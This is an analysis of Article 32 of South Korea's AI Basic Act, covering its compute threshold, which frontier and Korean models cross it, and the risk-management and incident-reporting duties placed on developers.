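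Korea's rules fit this defence only partly. They do not provide for the ministry to examine a model after it meets the compute threshold and before the duties apply, and the developer judges the risk itself. A model below the threshold gets no scrutiny under Article 32, however capable it is.

ITIF's proposal has its own weakness, because the tests would come after deployment. They can catch a faulty medical tool, which the developer can then withdraw. They are less useful if a developer has published a model's parameters, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. The institute would also have to choose which models to test. Choosing by sector would work for hospitals and banks but could miss a general-purpose model that helps people break into computer networks, a danger that isn't confined to one sector.

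Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has instead proposed that models undergo outside evaluation and safety checks whenever they reach certain levels of ability. 윤 compares this proposal with the Korean law and finds that they share a concern but use different methods. Amodei's checks would cover a very capable small model, which the Korean test misses. However, someone would have to keep measuring ability during development, and people would have to agree on what counts as a level. It would probably be best to use compute to decide which models to examine before release, and evidence of actual ability to add models that the compute threshold misses.

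### What the other two conditions add

A system must meet all three conditions, so the technology and risk conditions can exempt a system above 10^26 FLOP but cannot bring in one below it. They therefore correct only one of the two weaknesses of a fixed compute threshold. Efficient or distilled models below the threshold remain uncovered even if they meet the other two conditions.

The technology and risk conditions can exempt models that are large but harmless. A weather-forecasting model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would meet the compute condition, but its developer could argue that it poses no broad and serious risk. If training at this scale becomes ordinary, the technology condition will exempt many models without any change to the compute threshold.

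The risk condition makes it harder for a developer to predict whether Article 32 will apply. A developer can calculate its compute before training, but often cannot tell whether a model poses a broad and serious risk until somebody has tested it. The condition is also circular. Identifying and assessing risks is the first duty under Article 32, so a developer has to assess its model's risks to find out whether it must assess them. Careful developers will do so anyway, but a developer that carelessly decides, without much testing, that its model is safe then has no report to submit.

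A model that helps people carry out cyberattacks can still do so after a better model appears, but it may no longer be state-of-the-art, as the technology condition requires. The wording of the condition does not make clear whether the duties then end. Article 32 refers to a system's whole life, which suggests that they should continue. Assessing the condition only once, at release, would settle the question.

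On balance, the two conditions add more discretion than accuracy. The risk condition would be useful if developers could get a ruling on it, as they can for high-impact AI, and if the ministry published examples of systems that meet it and systems that do not. Without these, developers have most of the discretion.

Some critics think the ministry wanted a narrow rule. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government reduced the law's scope to the fewest possible entities. Its examples include the 10^26 threshold and the ministry's decision not to use its power to add to the list of high-impact fields. This criticism and ITIF's complaint that compute is too blunt can both be true, since a rule can cover very few systems and still choose them badly.

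The ministry may reconsider the compute criterion. In March 2026 it set up a study group of academics, industry associations and civil-society groups to look for ways to improve the Act. BSA, which is taking part, expects the group to examine whether cumulative compute is still an appropriate criterion, whether the duties should apply to models or systems, and who should bear them.

### The bills on dangerous models

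Assembly members have begun to propose other ways of selecting models. On 3 August 2026, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine other members introduced a bill that would let the state designate and manage high-risk AI models. Models could be designated for posing a serious danger to national security or public safety, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, a news report on the amendments then before the Assembly.

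The sponsors argue that the Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate system for managing high-risk models or responding to cyber threats. They overlook Article 32, which already requires risk management for some very large models. But the bill could cover models that Article 32 does not. If designation depends only on danger, the state could designate a distilled model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or an efficient one trained with a tenth of that.

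Unlike a numerical threshold, designation could be based on evidence about a particular model. But a developer could not know in advance whether the state would designate its model, and the state would first have to learn of the danger. Adding designation to the compute threshold would correct the error that the technology and risk conditions cannot, but replacing the threshold with designation would lose the early warning that is the best reason for counting compute.

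Another bill would regulate AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party introduced it on 25 June with eleven other members. Businesses would have to set the limits of an agent's authority beforehand and manage the security risks of connecting it to outside systems. These duties would depend on what a system does, so they could also apply to businesses whose agents run on small models.

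The two bills were among nine proposed amendments to the Act that members introduced between 22 June and 3 August. 안 reported that on 7 August two of the nine were open for public comment and the other seven were with the Assembly's science and ICT committee, so Kim Sung-won's bill was still at an early stage. The amendments compete with many other bills for the Assembly's attention. 조 (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화*, reported that members had introduced 477 AI-related bills in the current Assembly, at more than four times the monthly rate of the previous one. On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework for keeping new AI legislation consistent with the Act.

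## Which models cross the line

When the ministry announced the threshold on 17 September 2025, it said that no model in Korea or abroad met it yet, but that it expected some to do so soon. Asia News Network reported on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect, that the government still believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. Officials nonetheless described the safety duties as a world-first legislative step.

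Published estimates of training compute contradict this. The best known come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. In mid-2025 it estimated that Elon Musk's xAI had used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3, more than four times the Korean threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, which xAI released that July, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

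These estimates were public when the ministry held its briefing. That day, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects predictions on policy questions, opened a question on whether anyone would train a model with 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. The question's background text (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025) mentions that some recent models were thought to have passed 10^26 FLOP and gives Epoch's figure for Grok 4.

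| Model | Developer | Epoch's estimate (FLOP) | Multiple of the threshold | Epoch's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | about 5 × 10^26 | 5 | – |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 | High-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.64 | Low-precision |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (still in training) | Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 | 0.52 | High-precision |
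| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 5.0 × 10^25 | 0.5 | Speculative |

Epoch lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as probably above 10^25 but gives no figure, so the table may be missing other models that belong near the top.

### How far to trust the estimates

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the database, describes three ways to estimate training compute. Epoch uses the 6 × N × D formula where it can. Otherwise it calculates compute from the hardware, usually assuming that the chips reach 30 to 50 percent of their peak speed. If a developer publishes too little for either method, Epoch infers compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows.

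The last method is the weakest. Epoch AI tested it on models with known training compute and found an average error of a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 5. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the method's estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Epoch does not use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because their scores depend partly on computation after training.

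For Grok-3, errors of this size would not change the result. In its main database, Epoch AI expects records marked "Confident" to be right within a factor of 3, and a third of Grok-3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP is still 1.5 × 10^26. A rough hardware calculation gives a similar answer. xAI reportedly had about 100,000 H100 chips to train it, and running them for three months at 40 percent of peak speed comes to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The Korean count could be higher, because Korea's draft safety notice would add fine-tuning to the total, while Epoch records it separately.

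It is much less certain whether the models further down the table cross the threshold. Epoch's note on Claude Opus 4 gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, with the Korean threshold in the middle. GPT-4.5 would cross if its true compute were 1.6 times the estimate, and some of Epoch's later work suggests that it crossed. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of GPT-4.5's main training run at around 200 million dollars and the cost of training Grok 4 at around 500 million. If OpenAI paid the same price per operation as xAI, 200 million dollars bought about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

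### Why the government found none

The ministry may have counted only the training compute that developers disclosed. Developers of the largest models seldom publish this figure, and a regulator might reasonably refuse to treat an outside estimate as proof that a company has legal duties. But the lack of a disclosed figure above the threshold doesn't show that no model meets the standard.

Alternatively, the ministry may have relied on the conditions about technology and risk. Grok-3 was almost a year old in January 2026, so the ministry could have considered it no longer state-of-the-art. Grok 4 was newer, so exempting it would probably have required a finding that it posed no broad and serious risk, which the ministry does not appear to have published.

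This second explanation fits the January statement, which referred to "criteria" in general, better than the September one. According to Asia Business Daily, the official at the September briefing was speaking only of the 10^26 standard. The ministry's September claim was almost certainly wrong, because at least two models had passed 10^26 by then. The January statement could be correct only if the other two conditions exempted every model above the threshold.

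The ministry also does not appear to have named any model or developer since, or announced that it has received results under Article 32. A developer could have submitted results without the public knowing, because the article requires developers to report to the minister but does not require the minister to publish anything.

### The models of 2026

Epoch AI's May 2025 projections suggested at the time that models would soon cross the threshold, as the government had predicted. Epoch expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its conservative scenario had about 10 by 2027, and its aggressive one about 80. The projections counted a base model and its later variants as one model.

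The largest known training runs then stopped growing. Epoch AI calculates that the compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but in the second half of 2026 its summary still listed Grok 4, a model from July 2025, as the largest known run. Some developers may have kept larger runs secret. Developers had also found ways to improve their models without larger training runs.

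Epoch AI judges that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it performed better on many useful tasks. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Epoch roughly estimates that the new post-training techniques let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. It expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, and thought GPT-6 would probably take more than GPT-4.5.

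Anthropic provided firmer evidence in December 2026, when its co-founder and chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. He said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that had advanced the frontier of capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure also covers post-training, according to a later clarification.

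Most of Anthropic's 2026 models probably fall below the Korean threshold. If so, the company has no duties under Article 32 for them, however capable they are. The disclosure also makes Epoch's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 look too high. McCandlish's statement does not directly cover Opus 4, which came out in 2025, but an older model is unlikely to have needed more compute than most of its successors.

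"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov had earlier guessed that the first training of the Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26, and now thinks that several later Opus models used less than 10^26. If close observers can be wrong by a factor of three or more, the ministry would need the developer's records to establish whether a model near the threshold has crossed it.

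McCandlish's figure may also differ from a Korean total for the same models. 机器之心 describes the figure as the compute for a single training run, while the Act counts cumulative compute and the draft notice would include data preparation. Nesov speculates that one of the 2026 models, Opus 4.8, may have been partly distilled from Mythos 5, a larger model. If so, the total for Opus 4.8, which is already on the market, would depend on the unsettled question of how to count distillation. It could be below 10^26 counting only its own training compute, but above that if the ministry added the larger model's compute.

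Anthropic and OpenAI have both published another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares the two companies' results and discusses using loss to decide when developers should slow down. These figures can't be used to determine which models cross the Korean threshold, because better data and methods lower the loss without any increase in compute. Anthropic's chart also includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, which McCandlish's statement does not cover.

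backslashN considers the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing centres, since dangerous models may need less compute than their designers assumed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He supposed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. A developer could then match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26, which happens to be the Korean threshold. These are one commenter's guesses. Nesov also expects growth to resume, and guesses that a larger Anthropic model, with training planned for January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27.

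### How far away Korean models are

Most of the largest Korean language models are part of a government project. The ministry supports selected teams that are building foundation models (general-purpose models that others can adapt) without relying on foreign ones. It gives them chips, helps pay for data and awards them the title "K-AI company". Until 2027 it evaluates the teams every six months and reduces their number, according to Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026). The same ministry would enforce Article 32 against these teams if their models reached the threshold.

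The project began in August 2025 with SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver Cloud and NC AI were eliminated in January 2026, and a start-up, Motif Technologies, was added later. Three of the teams' first technical reports include enough detail to calculate training compute with the 6 × N × D formula. The table also includes EXAONE 4.0, which LG released in July 2025, before the project began.

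| Model | Developer | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | LG AI Research | 32 billion (all) | 14 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | 37 times |
| A.X K1 | SK Telecom | 519 billion (33 billion) | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | 50 times |
| K-EXAONE | LG AI Research | 236 billion (23 billion) | 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 66 times |
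| Solar Open | Upstage | 102 billion (12 billion) | about 20 trillion | 1.4 × 10^24 | 70 times |

EXAONE 4.0 is the smallest model in the table but took the most compute to train. A.X K1 has sixteen times as many parameters but uses about the same number for each token as EXAONE 4.0, and SK Telecom trained it on less text. The calculation leaves out most post-training, but even if including it doubled every total, EXAONE 4.0 would reach only about a twentieth of the threshold.

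Naver is no closer to the threshold. One of its recent open models, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, has 32 billion parameters, so Naver would have had to train it on about 520 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. That is more than 25 times as much text as Solar Open was trained on.

The four teams finished newer models in the first half of 2026. On 11 August the ministry announced that all four had entered Epoch's list of "notable" models, which Stanford University uses in its yearly AI Index. Being listed is little evidence of how much training compute they used, because a model can qualify by being highly cited or widely used, for example, or by costing more than a million dollars to develop. At two dollars per chip-hour, a million dollars of H100 time buys about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than one percent of the threshold.

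The newer models are almost certainly below the threshold too. Suppose a team had 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are a generation newer than the H100 and have a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second. If it ran them all at 40 percent of that speed for six months, the whole interval between two evaluations, it would use 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 14 percent of the threshold.

### What it would take to cross

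To reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a Korean developer would need about 13,000 B200 chips or 29,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed. Over Epoch's usual range of 30 to 50 percent, it would need between about 17,000 and 10,000 B200s. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones would roughly halve the number of chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch researcher You estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need 200,000 chips or more, which suggests a similar scale of 20,000 or more for 10^26 FLOP.

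Korea's announced plans would provide enough chips. In October 2025, Nvidia said it would supply the country with more than 260,000 chips, including up to 50,000 for the government, 60,000 for Naver, and up to 50,000 each for Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai Motor Group. If Naver used all 60,000 for one training run, and they were as fast as B200s, the run would pass 10^26 operations in about three weeks.

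No company is likely to do that. Transformer cites an estimate that 44 percent of OpenAI's compute goes to answering users, and You thought it would be "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up half its chips in one run for three months. Samsung and Hyundai want their chips largely for factories, cars and robots, and the government has to share its own among many users. A Korean developer could still cross the threshold by training a model on a quarter of Naver's allocation for a little over three months. Willingness to commit that much compute to one model is a bigger obstacle than the number of chips planned.

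Official policy points towards larger models. The government's action plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), aims to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, and its twelve fields of work include computing infrastructure and Korean-made models. But Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reported doubts about whether the national project's models could compete with the best foreign ones. Ha Jung-woo, the new standing vice chairman of the presidential AI strategy council and a former head of Naver Cloud's AI centre, wanted to review whether the project was still viable and left open the possibility of replacing it with a new project to build frontier models.

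If SK Telecom's training compute grew fivefold every year after A.X K1, matching the long-term trend at the frontier, it would reach 10^26 in the first half of 2028. A large state-funded training run could get it there sooner. But Korean developers can use the same efficient methods that kept most of the 2026 Claude models below the threshold, and they have more reason to because they have fewer chips.

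### Who has complained, and about what

In September 2025, Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer who leads the Korean branch of IAPP, noted that the threshold in the draft decree was ten times the European one and predicted that "very few models will ever meet the criteria". Min called the whole framework largely an empty shell and expected any serious oversight of AI in Korea to come from privacy law instead.

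Taken literally, "ever" was too strong, because Grok-3 and Grok 4 had probably already met the compute condition. But the forecast has held up well in practice, since the ministry has not publicly applied Article 32 to anyone and the efficiency gains of 2026 moved many capable models below the compute threshold. A few very large models can still meet the compute condition, so whether the rule applies to any model depends heavily on how the ministry interprets the other two conditions.

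SK Telecom, LG, Upstage and Naver do not appear to have publicly complained that the threshold will catch national champions as they grow. The closest argument comes from ITIF, an American think tank, which warns in the Korean version of its report that parts of the Act could deny Korean companies the scale and flexibility they need to compete globally. It blames the Act's broad definition of AI, rigid research obligations and preferences for small companies. It criticizes compute thresholds for a different reason, that they add paperwork without making companies more accountable.

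Companies ask the ministry about other parts of the Act. The ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, and 212 of them (46 percent) were about transparency, according to the Electronic Times report *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (조벼리, 2026). Businesses were still confused about how to label AI output and how to tell whether a system was high-impact. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) also listed the criteria for high-impact AI among industry's concerns six months after the Act took effect.

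No Korean developer is close enough to the threshold to suffer if a foreign competitor ignored its duties. Here too, no named company or association seems to have objected to Article 32 on the grounds that Korea could not enforce it against foreign companies, leaving Korean ones to carry the burden alone. That objection would make more sense for the labelling rules, which apply to Korean and foreign services alike.

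In its comments on the draft decree, CCIA, an American industry group, complained that the threshold would fall mainly on American developers. Epoch's mid-2025 list supports this prediction. Every model with an estimate above 10^26 is American, while the largest Chinese estimate, for Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, is 3.6 × 10^25. But the burden has so far been small, even for American developers. xAI is the only developer that Epoch confidently places above the threshold, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a leading American company can release most of its models without reaching it.

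There is no public evidence that the threshold has played a part in trade talks between Korea and the United States. Their November 2025 joint fact sheet commits them to avoid discrimination against American companies in rules on digital services. It gives network usage fees and the regulation of online platforms as examples and does not mention the AI Basic Act. Negotiators may have discussed the Act in private, and American officials could raise it later under the fact sheet's general wording.

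In August 2026, Ha told reporters that the United States had placed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, and that such controls could return at any time. Ha saw this as a reason for Korea to keep building its own frontier models, the kind most likely to bring a Korean developer under Article 32.

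## What developers above the line must do

Article 32 requires the developer of a qualifying system to manage the system's risks, prepare for safety incidents, and send the ministry the results. The Act describes each duty in a line or two, and most of the detail is in the safety guidelines, which the ministry published on the day the Act took effect. The guidelines cover every step from deciding whether a system qualifies to submitting the results, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines*. The ministry presents them as a reference document, which it may revise as the law, the technology or the risks change.

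In Eichen's summary of the decree and guidelines, most of these steps are things developers "must" do. However, a developer that skips a step found only in the guidelines breaks no binding rule if it complies with Article 32 in some other way.

### Managing risk

The developer first has to identify what could go wrong. Eichen lists systemic risks, errors, bias, security vulnerabilities and potential for misuse. To find them, the developer uses research, past incidents and red-team testing, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the system cause harm. The guidelines cover "reasonably foreseeable" risks, so developers don't have to anticipate every conceivable accident.

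Suppose a red team asks a new model to break into a copy of the software that controls a water plant, and the model succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts. The developer then has to assess this risk by its severity, materiality, likelihood, frequency and manageability. The severity is high, since a real attack could poison a city's water. The likelihood is harder to judge, because very few users would try such an attack but a popular chatbot has millions of users. Manageability presumably depends on whether the developer could notice an attempt and stop it.

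The assessors should come from several disciplines and be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. An in-house safety department would qualify, although it answers to the same chief executive as the teams whose product it might delay. Outside assessors would be more independent, but Eichen doesn't mention any requirement to hire them.

To mitigate the risks, the developer next ranks them by severity and likelihood, chooses measures against each, and has the plan approved by someone whose seniority depends on the risk. A team leader might approve a fix for clumsy translations, while the plan for the water plant would go to senior management. The developer then repeats the assessment to check whether the measures worked.

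If the model now succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts, somebody has to decide whether that is good enough. Eichen's account gives no level of risk at which a developer must withhold a system, so the developer apparently makes this decision itself. This is a serious weakness, because a developer could follow every step, document a grave remaining risk and release the model anyway. The ministry could argue that the developer had not really mitigated the risk, but it would have no agreed standard to cite.

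The AI Basic Act uses the word "safety" in several provisions, but Article 2 does not define it. *인공지능기본법상 안전 개념에 대한 법적 연구* (김종성 and 홍준호, 2026) points out this gap and argues that it affects the scope of the safety duties.

Eichen reports that developers must document their assessments and update them every quarter after release. These updates appear to be internal records. Developers make a further submission to the ministry only if a modification increases the risk or they discover a new risk.

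### Preparing for incidents

A developer also needs a process for noticing and handling safety incidents. Eichen describes these as events that significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights, or the safety of the public. For example, an AI system might produce illegal content, expose personal information or escape its operator's control. The developer sets its own criteria for what counts as an incident and monitors continuously for incidents and early warning signs.

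A dedicated team manages the response to incidents. Like the risk assessors, its members should come from several disciplines and be independent of the company's business interests, and they should be able to call on outside experts. The developer writes procedures for each stage, from recognising an incident to reviewing it, and trains everyone involved in the system's life cycle to follow them. Under the 2025 drafts, as Baker Botts describes them, businesses were also expected to stop or roll back faulty releases when necessary and to notify users.

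The draft safety notice of 2026 defines an incident differently. In the Korean text that BSA quotes, an incident occurs when a failure of the AI, or a similar cause, makes a risk materialise or seriously harms public safety. Only the harm to public safety has to be serious, and the draft's definition of "risk" sets no minimum level of harm. Read literally, the definition of an incident could therefore cover a small violation of one person's privacy.

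BSA says the draft clearly sets a high bar, which it supports, but it also warns, inconsistently, that developers might have to report every risk that materialises, however minor. The quoted words better fit the second reading. BSA wants the ministry to limit reportable incidents to specific harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage. That would be much easier to apply, but it would leave out most violations of fundamental rights. For example, a chatbot might expose the private conversations of a million people without causing any of those harms. Adding large leaks of personal data to the list would cover that case.

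BSA also argues that a broad definition would encourage developers to look for fewer risks, because a risk they never assessed could not later become a reportable incident. This is unconvincing because the draft's definition of risk does not depend on what the developer wrote in its assessment. A more realistic danger is that developers will report every inaccurate answer to be safe, which would make it hard for the ministry to find the cases that matter.

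Article 8(3) of the draft requires three reports to the ministry:

1. within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a report that it has happened;
2. within 7 days of the first report, a report on the initial response;
3. within 15 days of the first report, a report on how the developer resolved the incident.

The last report must cover the cause, the scale of the damage, follow-up measures including the removal of remaining risks, and a plan to prevent a repeat.

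The first report is due within 24 hours, but it only has to announce the incident, so the deadline is less demanding than it sounds. BSA asked for a longer one, closer to those in EU and Californian law. The 15-day limit is a bigger problem, because developers often cannot explain why a large model behaved as it did, and two weeks may not be enough to find out. BSA would replace the limit with a duty to report as soon as practicable, but that would let a slow developer postpone the report for months. A better rule would keep the 15 days but let the developer state what it doesn't yet know and complete the report later.

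It is also unclear when a developer becomes "aware" of an incident. BSA asks whether the 24 hours start when a company first suspects an incident, reasonably believes one has happened, or confirms it. It wants the ministry to choose confirmation. Waiting for confirmation would prevent reports of false alarms, but a company could delay its report by investigating slowly. Starting from reasonable belief would be a fair compromise.

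### Which time limits are binding

The duties themselves are in the Act and therefore binding. The status of the deadlines is less clear.

| Step | Time limit | Where the limit appears | Binding in August 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the first results | 3 months after finding that the system qualifies | 2025 draft notice; decree or guidelines | Only if it is in the decree |
| Submit again after a risk increases or a new one appears | 1 month | 2025 draft notice; decree or guidelines | Only if it is in the decree |
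| Update the risk assessment | Every quarter | Probably the guidelines | Probably not |
| Submit results regularly | Every year | 2025 draft notice | No |
| Report an incident | 24 hours, then 7 and 15 days | 2026 draft notice; probably the guidelines | No |

Baker Botts found the three-month and one-month limits in the September 2025 draft of the safety notice. Eichen, writing after the decree came out, gives the same limits but doesn't specify whether they come from the decree or the guidelines. If they are only in the guidelines, a developer that takes four months to submit its results has missed a recommended date, but Article 32(2) still requires it to submit them.

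The ministry probably put the time limits for incident reports (24 hours, 7 days and 15 days) in the guidelines first and now wants to make them binding. Eichen lists these limits, but BSA describes the 2026 draft as creating additional reporting duties, which would make little sense if the decree already contained them.

In the Korean text of the draft, the second and third periods, of 7 and 15 days, run from the day of the first report. A developer that uses the full 24 hours to file that report therefore has up to 16 days after becoming aware of the incident to file its last one. Eichen's English summary could mean instead that all three periods run from the moment the developer becomes aware of the incident.

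The annual submission is the requirement most in doubt. Baker Botts lists it as part of the 2025 draft, but neither Eichen nor BSA mentions it, so the ministry may have dropped it.

### From training to the first incident

This example uses an invented company, Garam, to show how the steps fit together. It assumes that the ministry has adopted the 2026 draft unchanged and that the three-month and one-month limits are also binding.

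| Date in 2027 | What happens | What Garam must do next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Training ends at 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Decide whether the system meets the other two conditions |
| 2 March | Garam finds that it does | Submit its results by 2 June |
| 15 April | Garam releases the model | Continue monitoring and update the assessment every quarter |
| 28 May | Garam submits its results | – |
| 5 July | Garam lets the model operate other companies' software, which raises the risk | Make a further submission by 5 August |
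| 12 October, 10:00 | A hospital tells Garam that the model has exposed patients' records | Report the incident by 10:00 on 13 October |
| 13 October, 09:00 | Garam makes its first report | Report on its initial response by 20 October and on the resolution by 28 October |

The ministry receives Garam's results six weeks after the release. Under the reported rules, the deadline depends on when the developer finds that its system qualifies, not on the release date. Garam was already required to manage the risks in April, but the ministry didn't have to read its assessment before the public could use the model, so it would discover a poor assessment only after the model was in use.

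If Garam had decided on 2 March that its system was exempt, it would have had nothing to submit, but writing down its reasons would still be sensible. 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, presents similar advice from the lawyer 이근우 on high-impact AI. Article 33 requires businesses to check in advance whether their AI is high-impact, and a company that decides it is not but keeps no record cannot prove that it checked. Article 32 contains no separate duty of this kind, but a written explanation would help Garam if the ministry later disagreed.

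In the October incident, Garam's reporting deadline depends on what "aware" means. If suspicion is enough, and a nurse had written to Garam's customer support on 8 October about another patient's details appearing on the screen, the first report would have been due on 9 October and Garam would have been four days late. If Garam had to confirm the leak first, it might have had longer than the table allows, because on 12 October it had only the hospital's report of the leak.

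Garam also depended on the hospital to tell it about the incident. According to BSA, the draft doesn't make clear which company in the supply chain has to report, and a developer may know nothing about an incident at a customer's site. BSA asks the ministry not to hold companies responsible for incidents they could not reasonably have known about. This is fair, but it would give developers little reason to find out. Garam could reduce the problem by adding a clause to its contracts that requires customers to report incidents to it. The ministry could also make such a clause mandatory.

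By 28 October, Garam has to report how many patients were affected and how it will prevent another leak. The report does not have to cover compensation for the patients. In November, 김동원 (2026) reported a broader complaint in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* from 강지원, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, who said that the Act lacks adequate procedures for deciding who is responsible when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident, and for compensating the people it harms. 강지원 also found it unclear who has which duties under the Act.

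### The unfinished safety notice

Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology announced drafting of guideline* dates the start of the ministry's work on the safety notice to 15 January 2025, less than three weeks after the National Assembly passed the Act. A first draft followed in September 2025. The decree and the guidelines came out in January 2026, in time for the Act to take effect, but the notice did not.

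The 2025 draft required a report within seven days of a serious incident, according to Baker Botts. The version open for comment in August 2026 shortened the deadline to 24 hours and added two later reports.

On 24 August the notice was still a draft, and it is unclear whether the ministry has adopted it since. In its comments of that date, BSA asked the ministry to wait until the study group on improving the Act had finished its review and the resulting amendments were settled. The ministry would then revise the draft and consult on it again. BSA had three main reasons:

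- A binding notice would settle some of the questions about Article 32 that the study group was expected to discuss, before the group had reached its conclusions.
- Companies would have to prepare documents, risk assessments and reporting procedures for rules that might soon change, and then pay to redo the work.
- The notice would add another layer to the Act, the decree and the guidelines, and the draft doesn't explain how it relates to the guidelines.

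The ministry had given BSA's first point some support in March, when it launched the study group and said that some of the opinions it had received would need further consultation or changes to the Act and decree. The ministry is not known to have replied publicly to the August request.

Postponing the notice would leave Article 32 in force, so this was a smaller request than the one BSA made in December 2025, when it asked the ministry to suspend Articles 31 to 36, which contain the main duties of businesses. The ministry refused the earlier request.

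For the same reason, a delay would help companies less than BSA suggests. Developers of qualifying systems would still have all their duties, and without the notice they can't be sure the ministry will accept their work. The cost of redoing that work is also a weak argument for delay, because a red-team test or an incident team would remain useful under almost any revision of the rules, and few companies train models large enough for Article 32 to require them.

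BSA's argument about the study group is stronger for the parts of the notice that would decide who has duties. If the ministry makes a company that modifies a model responsible for the whole system, and the study group then recommends the opposite, the company will have spent money on a duty that is soon removed. The ministry could avoid this by adopting the parts on methods and reporting now and postponing the disputed rules on responsibility until the group finishes. It would still have to explain which parts of the guidelines the notice replaces.

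BSA also wants the notice to let companies handle AI incidents through their existing procedures, such as those based on the American NIST Cybersecurity Framework or the international standard ISO/IEC 27035. This would be easy to grant. An attacker's misuse of a model is often a cybersecurity incident too, and two separate teams investigating it would probably get in each other's way. The existing procedures would need some additions to cover harm that a model causes when nobody has attacked it.

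### The AI Safety Institute

In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of articles, Article 12 of the Act provides for an AI Safety Institute (AISI), which some translations call the AI Safety Research Institute. Its tasks include studying risks, developing evaluation methods, and supporting safety work under Article 32. Developers submit their results to the minister, and Article 32 does not require the institute's approval before they release a model.

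AISI supports developers partly by explaining other countries' rules. In July 2026 it published a Korean guide to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. AISI's *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026) explains that the code's chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk. The guide could also help developers comply with Korean rules. Bae, Kim & Lee reported that the draft Korean safety guidelines referred to European and American standards to help companies follow several sets of rules, so a developer could probably reuse much of its testing and documentation.

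If a company reports that its model now breaks into the water plant's software in only 2 of 100 attempts, the ministry can't confirm this from the paperwork. AISI could repeat the test, but it would need access to the model, which Article 32 does not expressly require the developer to provide. It is also unclear whether the ministry passes the results to AISI.

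## Investigations, fines and the grace period

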